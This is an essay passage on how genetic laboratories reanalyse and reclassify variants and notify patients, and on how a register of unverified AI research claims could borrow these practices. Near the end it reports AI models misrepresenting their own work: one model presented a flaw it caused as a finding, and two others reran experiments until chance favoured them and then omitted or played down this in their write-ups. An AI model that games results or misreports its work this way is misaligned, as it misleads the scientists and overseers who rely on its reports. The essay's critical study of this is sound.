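Reviewing each variant took about five minutes in the first round and three in the second, and writing each patient's internal report took about 20. The total was roughly 43 hours, or about 80 minutes for each of the 33 likely diagnoses. This excludes the time clinicians then needed to judge the finding and contact the family, and Rockowitz and colleagues have not yet calculated a cost per diagnosis.

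Annotating 1,000 genomes for Talos costs about $11, so the main cost is expert time. In a test on critically ill children and their parents, Talos recovered 90% of the diagnoses within its scope and returned about 1.3 variants per family. If the undiagnosed group produced variants at the same rate, experts reviewed about 25 variants for each diagnosis. The true number is probably higher, because most of these patients had no parental data to help rule variants out. After the first run, experts had only one variant a month to review for every 200 patients, but these later runs produced only 8% of the diagnoses.

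Neither tool would have helped Joan. The Boston pilot excluded patients whose report already listed a variant, although the team is now extending it to them. Talos searches for variants that might explain a disease, so it would not report that one had become likely benign. Most reclassifications are downgrades, and a laboratory that automated only the search for diagnoses would need another way to find them.

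Rockowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which only one of 28 laboratories practised any automated reanalysis. The Australian laboratory VCGS now runs an automated tool, Talos, every month on the data of eligible undiagnosed patients tested since 2019, according to its *Automated reanalysis using Talos*. The service is free, and VCGS contacts the referring team before it amends a report. If the patient has developed new symptoms, the clinician must request a manual reanalysis, for which there is a fee.

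### Which amended reports go first?

After a laboratory reclassifies a variant, it has to post the new class in ClinVar and amend the patient's report, and it can do one and forget the other. In the 26 Seattle cases, the new class never reached the patient. Some of the conflicts between the four US laboratories arose because a laboratory had not updated ClinVar.

Amending reports is a lot of work for a large laboratory. Myriad sent nearly 60,000 amended reports in ten years. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to update a report whenever a variant's class changes, but they accept that some will have to prioritize among updates that no clinician has requested.

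| Priority | Change |
|---|---|
| Highest | A confident class (pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign) becomes uncertain or moves to the opposite side |
| Second | An uncertain variant becomes benign, likely benign, pathogenic or likely pathogenic |
| Lowest | The variant stays on the same side, such as likely pathogenic to pathogenic |

If the laboratory uses subclasses, a move between VUS-low and VUS-high probably ranks above the lowest group.

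Mighton and colleagues give top priority to overturned confident results because they are rare and unexpected. A patient with a VUS should know that her result may change, and should not have acted on it. A patient with a pathogenic result has no reason to ask whether it has changed, and she may be planning surgery because of it. Her relatives may have stopped their own check-ups after testing negative for a variant that turned out to be harmless. These overturned results are also few enough for any laboratory to handle. At Myriad, 76 variants with a confident label moved to a different group, compared with 2,045 uncertain ones.

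Some of the priorities for sending updated results are less convincing. A change from likely benign to uncertain gets the highest priority, even though doctors shouldn't act on either result. A change from uncertain to pathogenic comes second, even though it can lead to surgery or a new drug. The second group also includes downgrades, which are far more common than upgrades and rarely affect treatment. A laboratory that can't send every update should probably move the upgrades in the second group into the first.

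Clinicians also have reason to want updates prioritized, because a doctor who receives many that don't change the overall result may stop reading them carefully. In *Comparison of The Results of Sponsored Genetic Testing Panels*, the study of eye disease tests, 52 of Invitae's 59 amendments (88%) left the overall result unchanged. *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing*, a European guideline on breast and ovarian cancer, at least requires a new report to state that it replaces the old one.

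Some laboratories don't automatically report a reclassification unless someone asked for the review. In *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects*, Dutch laboratory geneticists said that when a new patient prompts a reclassification, they don't by default tell earlier patients' clinicians. They do so if they think the change matters for care, but some also thought that judging this was the job of the clinician, who can't do it without knowing about the change.

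### From the laboratory to the clinic

All six Australian laboratories said they routinely tell clinics about upgrades, but only four of the nine clinic representatives said they routinely hear about them. The notices may have gone to staff who had left, or the two groups may have meant different things by "routinely"; the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Eight of the nine representatives said their databases were out of date because they did not know about the changes.

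Clinicians can also fail to tell patients about an amended report. Makhnoon, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification*, reviewed the records of 2,715 patients with a VUS at four US cancer centres. Two patients learned of a reclassification three or more years late because the laboratory sent the amended report to the clinician who ordered the test, who never told them. There may have been other cases, since the records did not always document whether patients were told.

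A well-organised clinic can do much better. *Characterization of variant reclassification and patient re-contact in a cancer genetics clinic* (2022) covers a US service with several branches. Staff tried to contact the patient in 97.4% of cases, after a median of 13 days, though the longest delay was 589 days. Some of these attempts may not have reached the patient. Laboratories had prompted 99.1% of the changes in the study, and the clinic could not count changes that no laboratory had reported to it. The Seattle team found such changes by starting from ClinVar.

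In Boston's pilot, much work remained after a finding. For 24 of the 42 patients with a candidate variant, the hospital had to find a new clinician, often because the original one had left. Of the 33 patients with a likely diagnosis, five were unreachable, two had died, and researchers already knew about the variants of another five. Fifteen cases were still in progress. Only six patients had received a new report, one with a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant and five with a VUS that could still help their care.

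Part of the delay arose because a certified laboratory had to confirm each finding before anyone told the family. The hospital's current laboratory, GeneDx, had sequenced 20 of the 42 patients and offered each of them one free reanalysis. For those who had already used it, clinicians had to ask the insurer to approve a separate test, and the hospital set money aside in case the insurer refused.

### What patients and relatives gained

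Makhnoon and colleagues found 27 upgrades from uncertain to pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and 12 of them changed the patient's care. Three of the 12 patients had preventive surgery, and the others began or increased screening. One woman's insurer would not pay to remove her ovaries, so she had ovarian cancer screening instead. Eight other patients had already had the relevant operation or screening for other reasons. For two patients, too little time had passed to judge the upgrade's effect. Three had no later data, and two had died before the upgrade. Earlier upgrades would probably change care for more people.

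 Upgrades that arrive sooner would probably change care for more people.

Downgrades matter to patients too, even when treatment stays the same. Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, interviewed 20 adults after laboratories had reclassified their variants. Most wanted to hear about a change in either direction, and many took the news as a sign that someone was still looking after them. People who have lost touch with their clinic are missing from such interviews, and they might describe the system differently.

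A clinic need not put the same effort into reporting every change. Staff at the Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center in Tennessee phone patients about important changes and then send a letter with the new report, according to *Patient perspectives on variant reclassification after cancer susceptibility testing*. If a downgrade does not affect care, they send only a letter or a patient portal message. One patient in the study had learned of a reclassification from a relative tested at another clinic.

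Relatives are the last to hear, and usually only the patient can tell them. *The impact of VUS reclassification on reproductive decision making* describes three children conceived with eggs from the same donor. All three had the same uncertain variant and adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that can destroy the brain's white matter. The clinic told the other two families only after one child had died at age five, and doctors then treated the surviving children. Donor families can't warn one another if they don't know who the others are, so the clinic was the only link between them.

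Britain has a partial solution. Izatt says that when a laboratory there upgrades a variant, it tells the country's other laboratories so that they can notify everyone affected. This can reach a cousin who was tested at a different hospital, but not one who has never been tested.

### When a laboratory closes or is sold

Claritas Genomics, a laboratory that tested many of Boston Children's Hospital's patients, closed in 2017. In January 2018 the hospital received the raw sequencing data of 576 patients and 493 relatives. The data came without a usable list of the variants Claritas had reported, and only 42 of the 576 patients had symptoms recorded in standard terms. As a result, the hospital's reviewers spent time on nine variants that were already in the patients' health records.

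The pilot found candidate variants in 22 of the 505 Claritas patients (4.4%), compared with 20 of the 1,639 other patients (1.2%), probably because the Claritas tests were older. Findings in the Claritas patients were also harder to follow up. Many of these patients had not visited the hospital for years and no longer had a clinician there. Claritas could not reanalyse their data, so a different laboratory had to confirm any finding from a new sample.

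These patients were lucky that the hospital had the data. If a laboratory closes and its files are lost, the variants it reported may still have entries in ClinVar, but nobody will update those entries or know which patients to call.

A laboratory's sale or merger can interrupt updates to patients. Labcorp bought most of Invitae's business in 2024 after Invitae filed for bankruptcy. After such a sale, the seller's past patients can keep receiving updates only if the buyer takes over the variant database, the stored data and the clinicians' contact details. The buyer may also have classified some of the same variants differently, in which case it would have to choose one classification for each and amend the reports that gave the other.

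Hospitals can protect themselves by keeping their own copies of test data. Since 2019, Boston Children's has received each patient's raw data from GeneDx, along with a structured list of the reported variants and their classifications. Rockowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this suits a large research hospital that sends nearly all its tests to one laboratory. A small clinic like the one where Joan's counsellor worked would probably have only the paper report.

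## What carries over to AI conclusions that cannot yet be checked?

A laboratory that reports a VUS gives a patient a conclusion that nobody can check yet and that the laboratory may have to change years later. Researchers who use AI systems now have a similar problem, because the systems produce hypotheses and findings faster than anyone can test them. People have to decide whether to use a claim before the evidence to settle it exists.

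Nobody appears to have published a comparison between reclassifying genetic variants and revising AI conclusions that cannot yet be checked, so the comparison here is an untested argument. The closest work comes from computer scientists who are building records of what AI agents claim and why. Much of what genetics does could be copied, but the hardest parts to copy depend on things AI claims lack, such as a standard name for each claim and several judges who make different mistakes.

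### Which AI conclusions have this problem?

Some AI output needs no register because a computer can check it. A computer-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a small program verifies every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows, no matter who or what wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, but this takes far less work than checking the proof by hand.

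Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that biology has no program that can check a predicted protein function, which has to be tested in a living system. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) likewise contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

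The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested proteins that Anthropic's AI model Claude had designed to bind to chosen targets. A laboratory can make such a protein and measure whether it binds, so the claim is uncertain only until the test, but a claim about what an enzyme does in nature can stay uncertain for years.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. ClinVar has a similar backlog of variants of uncertain significance.

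The survey didn't measure how good the waiting hypotheses are. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that Codreanu suspects many are worth considering. A geneticist would say that the prior, the probability that a hypothesis is true before it is tested, is missing. If half of the hypotheses are true, a scientist can reasonably plan around a promising one, but if only one in fifty is true, she should wait for the test.

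Scientists also check AI output unevenly. In Codreanu's survey, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the messages of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that they followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance by asking for a check or a revision. They may have checked some of the other answers in a library or at the bench.

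### One discovery, several claims

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) provides an example of the problem. The company had asked Claude agents to search a huge database for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Beside its gene is a long run of repeated DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. The team named the system ART.

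The announcement contains several claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Claim | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene | Anyone with the viruses' DNA sequence can confirm it |
| The repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs | Laboratory tests support it |
| The enzyme is active and works on those RNAs | The team has not shown this |
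| The system can edit genes | There is no evidence yet |
| Nobody had noticed the system before | A Copenhagen researcher disputes this |

A single label for the whole discovery would understate the evidence for the repeats or overstate the evidence for the gene editing. Genetic laboratories avoid this by classifying a variant for each disease separately, and a register of AI claims would likewise need to classify each claim on its own.

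If each of the 3,564 families had a 1% chance of looking remarkable by accident, about 36 would, more than the 19 that the agents reported. So a claim from a wide search deserves a lower starting probability than one that somebody set out to test, although ART passed further tests and is unlikely to be an accident of this kind. The ACMG treats a VUS in a healthy person more cautiously than one in a patient with symptoms for much the same reason. Each register entry should therefore record how many candidates the system looked at.

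### Graded classes with stated probabilities

"Likely pathogenic" is useful because the label corresponds to a probability and the rules fix how much each kind of evidence counts. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes the nearest AI equivalent, a registry in which an agent records each hypothesis with a starting probability and a written reason. When the agent adds an experiment, simulation or paper as evidence, it records whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, refutes it or is inconclusive, and then assigns a new probability.

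A genetic laboratory can adjust the strength of a criterion within limits, but the AI agent in this registry can raise a hypothesis from 40% to 70% on any evidence, as long as it writes down a reason. Its probabilities might still be accurate. To find out, someone would have to collect the hypotheses that stood at 70%, wait until tests had settled them, and see whether about seven in ten were true. When Harrison and Rehm tried this for "likely pathogenic", they could judge only the few classifications that had changed.

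For computational evidence, the registry changes the probability only if the agent certifies that the test was set up properly and the result is valid. This safeguard is weak when the same agent ran the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that the research group Epoch AI gave to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The model set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test. An agent that misses such a flaw would also certify the result, so someone else should certify it.

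Probabilities can also be right on average but wrong in a particular field. Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration* describes this problem in programs that predict a variant's effect, where calibrating across the whole genome hides how much their performance differs between genes. AI claims would likewise need a separate calibration for each field. But ClinGen's experts had too few variants of known class to calibrate each gene separately, and most fields of science would have too few settled claims.

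*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects a single score for claims that a shared AI system protects private data, because a proof and an experiment give different kinds of confidence. It proposes a register in which each entry states what the evidence covers, how strong it is, who is responsible and what the known blind spots are. Proofs and experiments do differ in this way, but a person who has to act still needs some probability to weigh the harm of a wrong decision against the benefit of a right one. ClinVar provides both a summary class and, in the records beneath it, the evidence.

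*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) labels an AI system's claims as supported, drifted (the claim has moved away from its evidence) or unverifiable, without attaching numbers. These labels describe how well a claim matches its evidence, so a supported claim can still be false if the evidence was poor. Readers may also misunderstand "unverifiable", just as patients and non-expert clinicians misread uncertain genetic results. *AI in Variant Analysis* (2026) warns that inconclusive results can falsely reassure people or distress them.

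### A public register

ClinVar works because thousands of competing laboratories post to one archive in one format. An AI counterpart would have to accept claims from any company's system, each with the model version, date, evidence and name of a responsible person.

Parts of this exist inside single projects. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives every claim its own record, with links to the evidence and the result of each check. A reviewer can then list every claim in a draft paper whose evidence does not exist or whose figures differ from the source. Anthropic says every output of Claude Science, its research workbench, has a history users can audit. But neither would show a scientist that a model in another project had made the opposite claim.

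*The AIMe registry for artificial intelligence in biomedical research* describes a register that is open to the whole field and lets the community revise entries. The register lists AI models rather than their conclusions, so it is closer to a directory of laboratories than to ClinVar. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) proposes a protocol for publication records that outsiders could show to be false, which might supply the format for a broader register.

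Laboratories have a reason to post to ClinVar, since another laboratory's patient may provide the evidence needed to classify their own variant. AI companies and their users have less to gain from sharing and more to lose. A company may not want a public list of its model's mistakes, and a scientist may not want rivals to see her ideas. The dispute over ART is an example. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre kept drafts of his doctoral work on a private Claude account and says they describe the same finding. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work. Outsiders cannot compare his drafts with Claude's finding because his work is unpublished.

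A register could deal with this by allowing sealed entries. The author would post a date and a digital fingerprint of the text, and publish the text later. Anyone could then verify that the text had existed on that date. This would settle who was first, but other scientists couldn't use the claim until its author published the text.

The number of reports would be another difficulty. If agents ran searches like the one for ART back to back, they would file about 7,700 reports a year, nearly three-quarters of the total number of variants ClinGen's panels had classified by June 2025. Most AI entries would therefore have no expert review, and a register would have to make this obvious, as ClinVar does with its stars.

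It would also need negative results. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked scientists to rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and 6,749 replied. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that something has no effect, while people proposed them more freely. Much of ClinVar's value comes from its benign variants. If agents posted only positive claims, readers would have little idea which explanations others had already ruled out.

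### Outlier review when the reviewers share a model

In genetics, asking laboratories that disagree with the majority to review a variant again is useful because laboratories have seen different patients. Doing the same for AI conclusions would require reviewers that tend to make different mistakes, and there is reason to doubt that AI models do.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that an AI checker approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 9. If a second checker has the same error rate e, the chance that both are wrong about a claim is

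P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors (ρ = 0), both approve 81% of true claims and 1% of false ones, and the odds rise 81-fold. With a correlation of 0.5, they approve 85.5% of true claims and 5.5% of false ones, and the odds rise only 15.5-fold. The second opinion has then added a factor of 1.7 instead of 9. If the errors are identical, it adds nothing.

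Direct measurements of this correlation for scientific claims are hard to find, but Evans offers indirect evidence. Models that answered without first working through a problem produced a narrow range of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. Models can produce similar ideas without making the same errors, and newer reasoning models' ideas may be more varied still.

Shared errors are also plausible because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and consult the same databases. Anthropic lists problems in those databases that can mislead AI agents working in biology, such as partial genomes that look complete and inconsistent labels that hide relevant records. Two unrelated models could easily make the same mistake as a result.

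Many AI agents can also look like many independent laboratories. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance. If all 35 laboratories ran on one model, a register should count their agreement as little more than a single opinion. An AI register that copied ClinVar's rule of giving two stars when two submitters agree could give them to two copies of one program.

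Majority voting is even riskier when the dissenter is a person. Evans found that AI systems that judge ideas agree only weakly with experts, so a panel of them could outvote the one expert who was right. An AI register could instead begin each review with the claim that has the least independent evidence.

Anyone with access to several models could measure how correlated their errors are. They would ask each model to judge claims that experiments settled after the models' training data ended, then count how often two models were wrong together. If two models each err on 10% of claims and are both wrong on 1%, their errors are independent. If they are both wrong on 8%, the second model adds little as a check on the first.

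### Flagging without deletion

ClinVar keeps an outdated record visible but stops counting it. Software that does this for AI claims already exists. The registry in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* only adds entries, so a refuted hypothesis stays in it along with its history. The system in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability* lets new evidence supersede an old claim.

Neither arrangement guarantees that somebody will answer for the claim. Even genetic laboratories often fail to respond to challenges, and an AI company may have withdrawn the model that made the claim and replaced it with one that did not do the original work. Each entry therefore needs a person or institution that will respond.

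Deleting false claims from the register would do more harm with AI claims than with variants. Other models may already have trained on text that contains a false claim, and deleting the register entry wouldn't remove the claim from those models. If the entry were kept and visibly flagged, search tools or the people who prepare the next model's training data could at least find the flag.

### What should prompt a second look?

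The triggers that laboratories use for reviewing variants have equivalents for AI conclusions. A scientist about to rely on a claim could ask for a review, as a clinician does, and a new dataset could prompt one, as a new carrier does. Zitnik imagines AI systems that continuously review hypotheses against incoming results, much as Talos already does with stored genetic data. *Privacy Foundations* proposes re-evaluating the affected claims whenever a model, a tool or a collaborating institution changes.

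The FDA allows the manufacturer of an AI medical device to submit a change plan, which describes future software updates and the tests each must pass. The plan does not cover answers the device has already given. Researchers have also run newer software on stored mammograms to see whether it would have caught cancers that radiologists missed. This resembles reanalyzing old genetic data, but the usual aim is to evaluate the software. Services that routinely re-read old scans and call patients back seem to be rare or nonexistent.

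Paragon Health Institute proposes that hospitals retest AI devices at intervals that grow longer if the devices' output stays stable. That makes sense for devices because each retest provides new evidence, but it would be a poor rule for conclusions, which can look stable simply because nobody has tested them again.

Money is as much an obstacle for AI as it is in genetics. CHAI's *The Regulation of Uncertainty* (2025) argues that hospitals and developers will not volunteer to monitor AI devices after approval unless the FDA offers clear risk criteria, an easy method and a way to pay for the work.

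A new model can also change a claim's class without new evidence. *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models* (2023) examined whether GPT-4 judged evidence about variants differently over time or from one run to the next. The people who keep the register should therefore run a new model on the old evidence before adding new evidence. Readers could then tell whether the model or the evidence had changed the result.

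### Who relied on the result?

*Recontacting in clinical practice* describes what happened when laboratories reclassified the BRCA1 variant c.594-2A>C, which they had called pathogenic. Britain's Association for Clinical Genomic Science sent out an alert to find everyone who had tested positive for it. The search was possible because laboratories know whom they have tested.

An AI company may know who received an answer, but it rarely knows who acted on it. If a scientist copies a claim into a grant application, for example, the company has no record of it. Public incident databases collect reports only after AI systems have caused harm, and they don't list the other people who relied on the same answer.

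Voluntary sign-up is a better model. ClinGen's GenomeConnect follows its participants' variants in ClinVar and notifies them when a variant's classification changes, according to *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (2026). People who use an AI claim could subscribe to its entry in the same way. Each institution could keep its own list of subscribers and pass on the register's alerts, so their names need not be public. ClinVar works without patients' names in the same way.

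Relying on people to sign up misses those who don't think to do so. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* uses AI to find such people in genetics by searching online patient communities for outdated classifications. Its standard for the messages would suit any AI system that reports an uncertain conclusion. A message must name what is uncertain and who can resolve it, and must not make confident claims without support.

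One agent's conclusion can also become another agent's evidence, so when a conclusion is reversed, those that rely on it need to be reviewed too. The records in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability* can cite earlier claims as evidence, so software could find everything that depends on a false one. In this respect AI claims are easier to handle than variants, because nobody can trace every decision a family made after a genetic test.

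Somebody still has to send the alert. *Recontacting in medical genetics* cites Paul Appelbaum and colleagues, who divide the work into storing the data, starting a review, carrying it out and contacting the patient. AI projects have made the most progress on storing the data. On contacting patients, Stergachis complains that in genetics "the shared responsibility is no one's responsibility", the Brotman Baty Institute reports. An AI register would do better to make whoever posted a claim responsible for posting its reversal, and the register itself responsible for telling subscribers.

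### One entry from claim to reversal

An invented example shows how these practices would work together. An AI agent at a university hospital analyses old patient records and concludes that a gut bacterium breaks down a heart drug, so people who carry the bacterium get too little of the drug. The hospital posts this conclusion in a fixed form that names the bacterium, the drug, the dose and the experiment that would test the claim. One in five past claims of this type held up, so the odds for this one start at 1 to 4. The multipliers in the table are also invented.

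| Month | Event | Odds | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital posts the claim | 1:4 | 20% | Uncertain |
| 0 | Carriers of the bacterium have less of the drug in their blood (×4) | 1:1 | 50% | Uncertain |
| 0 | Software predicts that a bacterial enzyme fits the drug (×2) | 2:1 | 67% | Uncertain |
| 1 | A second agent running on the same model agrees (×1) | 2:1 | 67% | Uncertain |
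| 6 | A second hospital reports the same pattern in its patients (×5) | 10:1 | 91% | Likely true |
| 14 | In a laboratory, the bacterium leaves the drug intact (÷20) | 1:2 | 33% | Uncertain |
| 15 | A curator finds that both hospitals had used the same shared database (÷5) | 1:10 | 9% | Likely false |

By month 6 a hospital pharmacy has subscribed to the entry and started measuring drug levels in patients who carry the bacterium. Another agent has used the claim as evidence that an antibiotic would make the drug work better. The pharmacy made a sensible choice, because an extra blood test does little harm if the claim is false. Raising everyone's dose at 91% would have made sense only if the harm from an unnecessary increase was less than ten times the benefit of a needed one.

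The laboratory result in month 14 triggers a review, and the register alerts the pharmacy and the people responsible for the antibiotic claim. The review finds that the same patients were counted twice because of the shared database. The entry stays visible, with a flag and the reason for it. The probability falls no lower than 9% because bacteria in a dish may behave differently from bacteria in the gut, so a test in volunteers could still support the claim.

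The second agent's agreement added no weight because that agent ran on the same model and read the same records as the first. If the register had counted the agreement as independent evidence with a factor of 9, the claim would have reached 95% and the label "likely true" in month 1, before anyone had collected new data. After both corrections, it would still have been at 47%.

### Where the comparison fails

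A variant has a standard name, so every laboratory that finds c.594-2A>C in BRCA1 can look it up. AI claims are written in ordinary language. One agent may write that a bacterium "breaks down" a drug and another that it "reduces absorption", which may or may not mean the same thing. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* allows an agent to merge hypotheses that answer the same question, but someone has to judge whether they do. A fixed form for stating claims works for narrow ones like the one about the heart drug, but it would not work for a claim that ageing is mainly a disorder of the immune system, because people would disagree about which experiment would settle it.

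Laboratories ask whether each variant causes a particular disease. The answer may be hard to find, but it changes little from year to year. An AI system's claim about a computer program or an epidemic can become false within months, so some entries in a record of such claims would need an expiry date.

An AI agent writes a persuasive report on its own result, whereas nobody does this for a variant. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train AI. Neither came close to the published method that served as the standard. Both reran almost identical experiments until chance made a useless technique look good. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up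 mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

Human scientists do this too, and genetic laboratories have relied on published cases that were wrong. But a laboratory usually judges evidence that other people gathered, while an AI agent may produce the claim, the experiment and the report. The points system assumes that an assay result means the same thing no matter who needs it. For AI claims, this is safe only if the register holds the log of every run, including those the agent left out, and someone other than the agent decides which runs count. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability* takes a step in this direction by keeping separate records of the claim, its evidence and the result of the check.

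The last difficulty is that AI models change within months, whereas Myriad calculated its reclassification rates from ten years of tests and Invitae from eight. New models came out after Owen and Bye built their test but before they published it. One model's track record may therefore be a poor guide to the next model's.

A register would need only about 140 settled claims to estimate a success rate of about 90% to within five percentage points (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). But if claims settled as slowly as Invitae's uncertain variants, 7.3% of which changed class in eight years, it would have to start with about 1,900 claims and wait eight years for 140 to settle. The first claims to settle would also be a biased sample, as in genetics, because people test what is easy to test or important to them.

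Testing a random sample would avoid both problems. Researchers could draw 140 claims from the register and test them all, whether or not anyone was interested in the answers. Genetics came close to this with the BRCA2 experiments, which tested variants whether or not they had been seen in patients. Testing 140 claims is manageable with cheap laboratory tests but not with clinical trials, and even the cheap tests would have to be repeated for each field and probably for each new generation of models.
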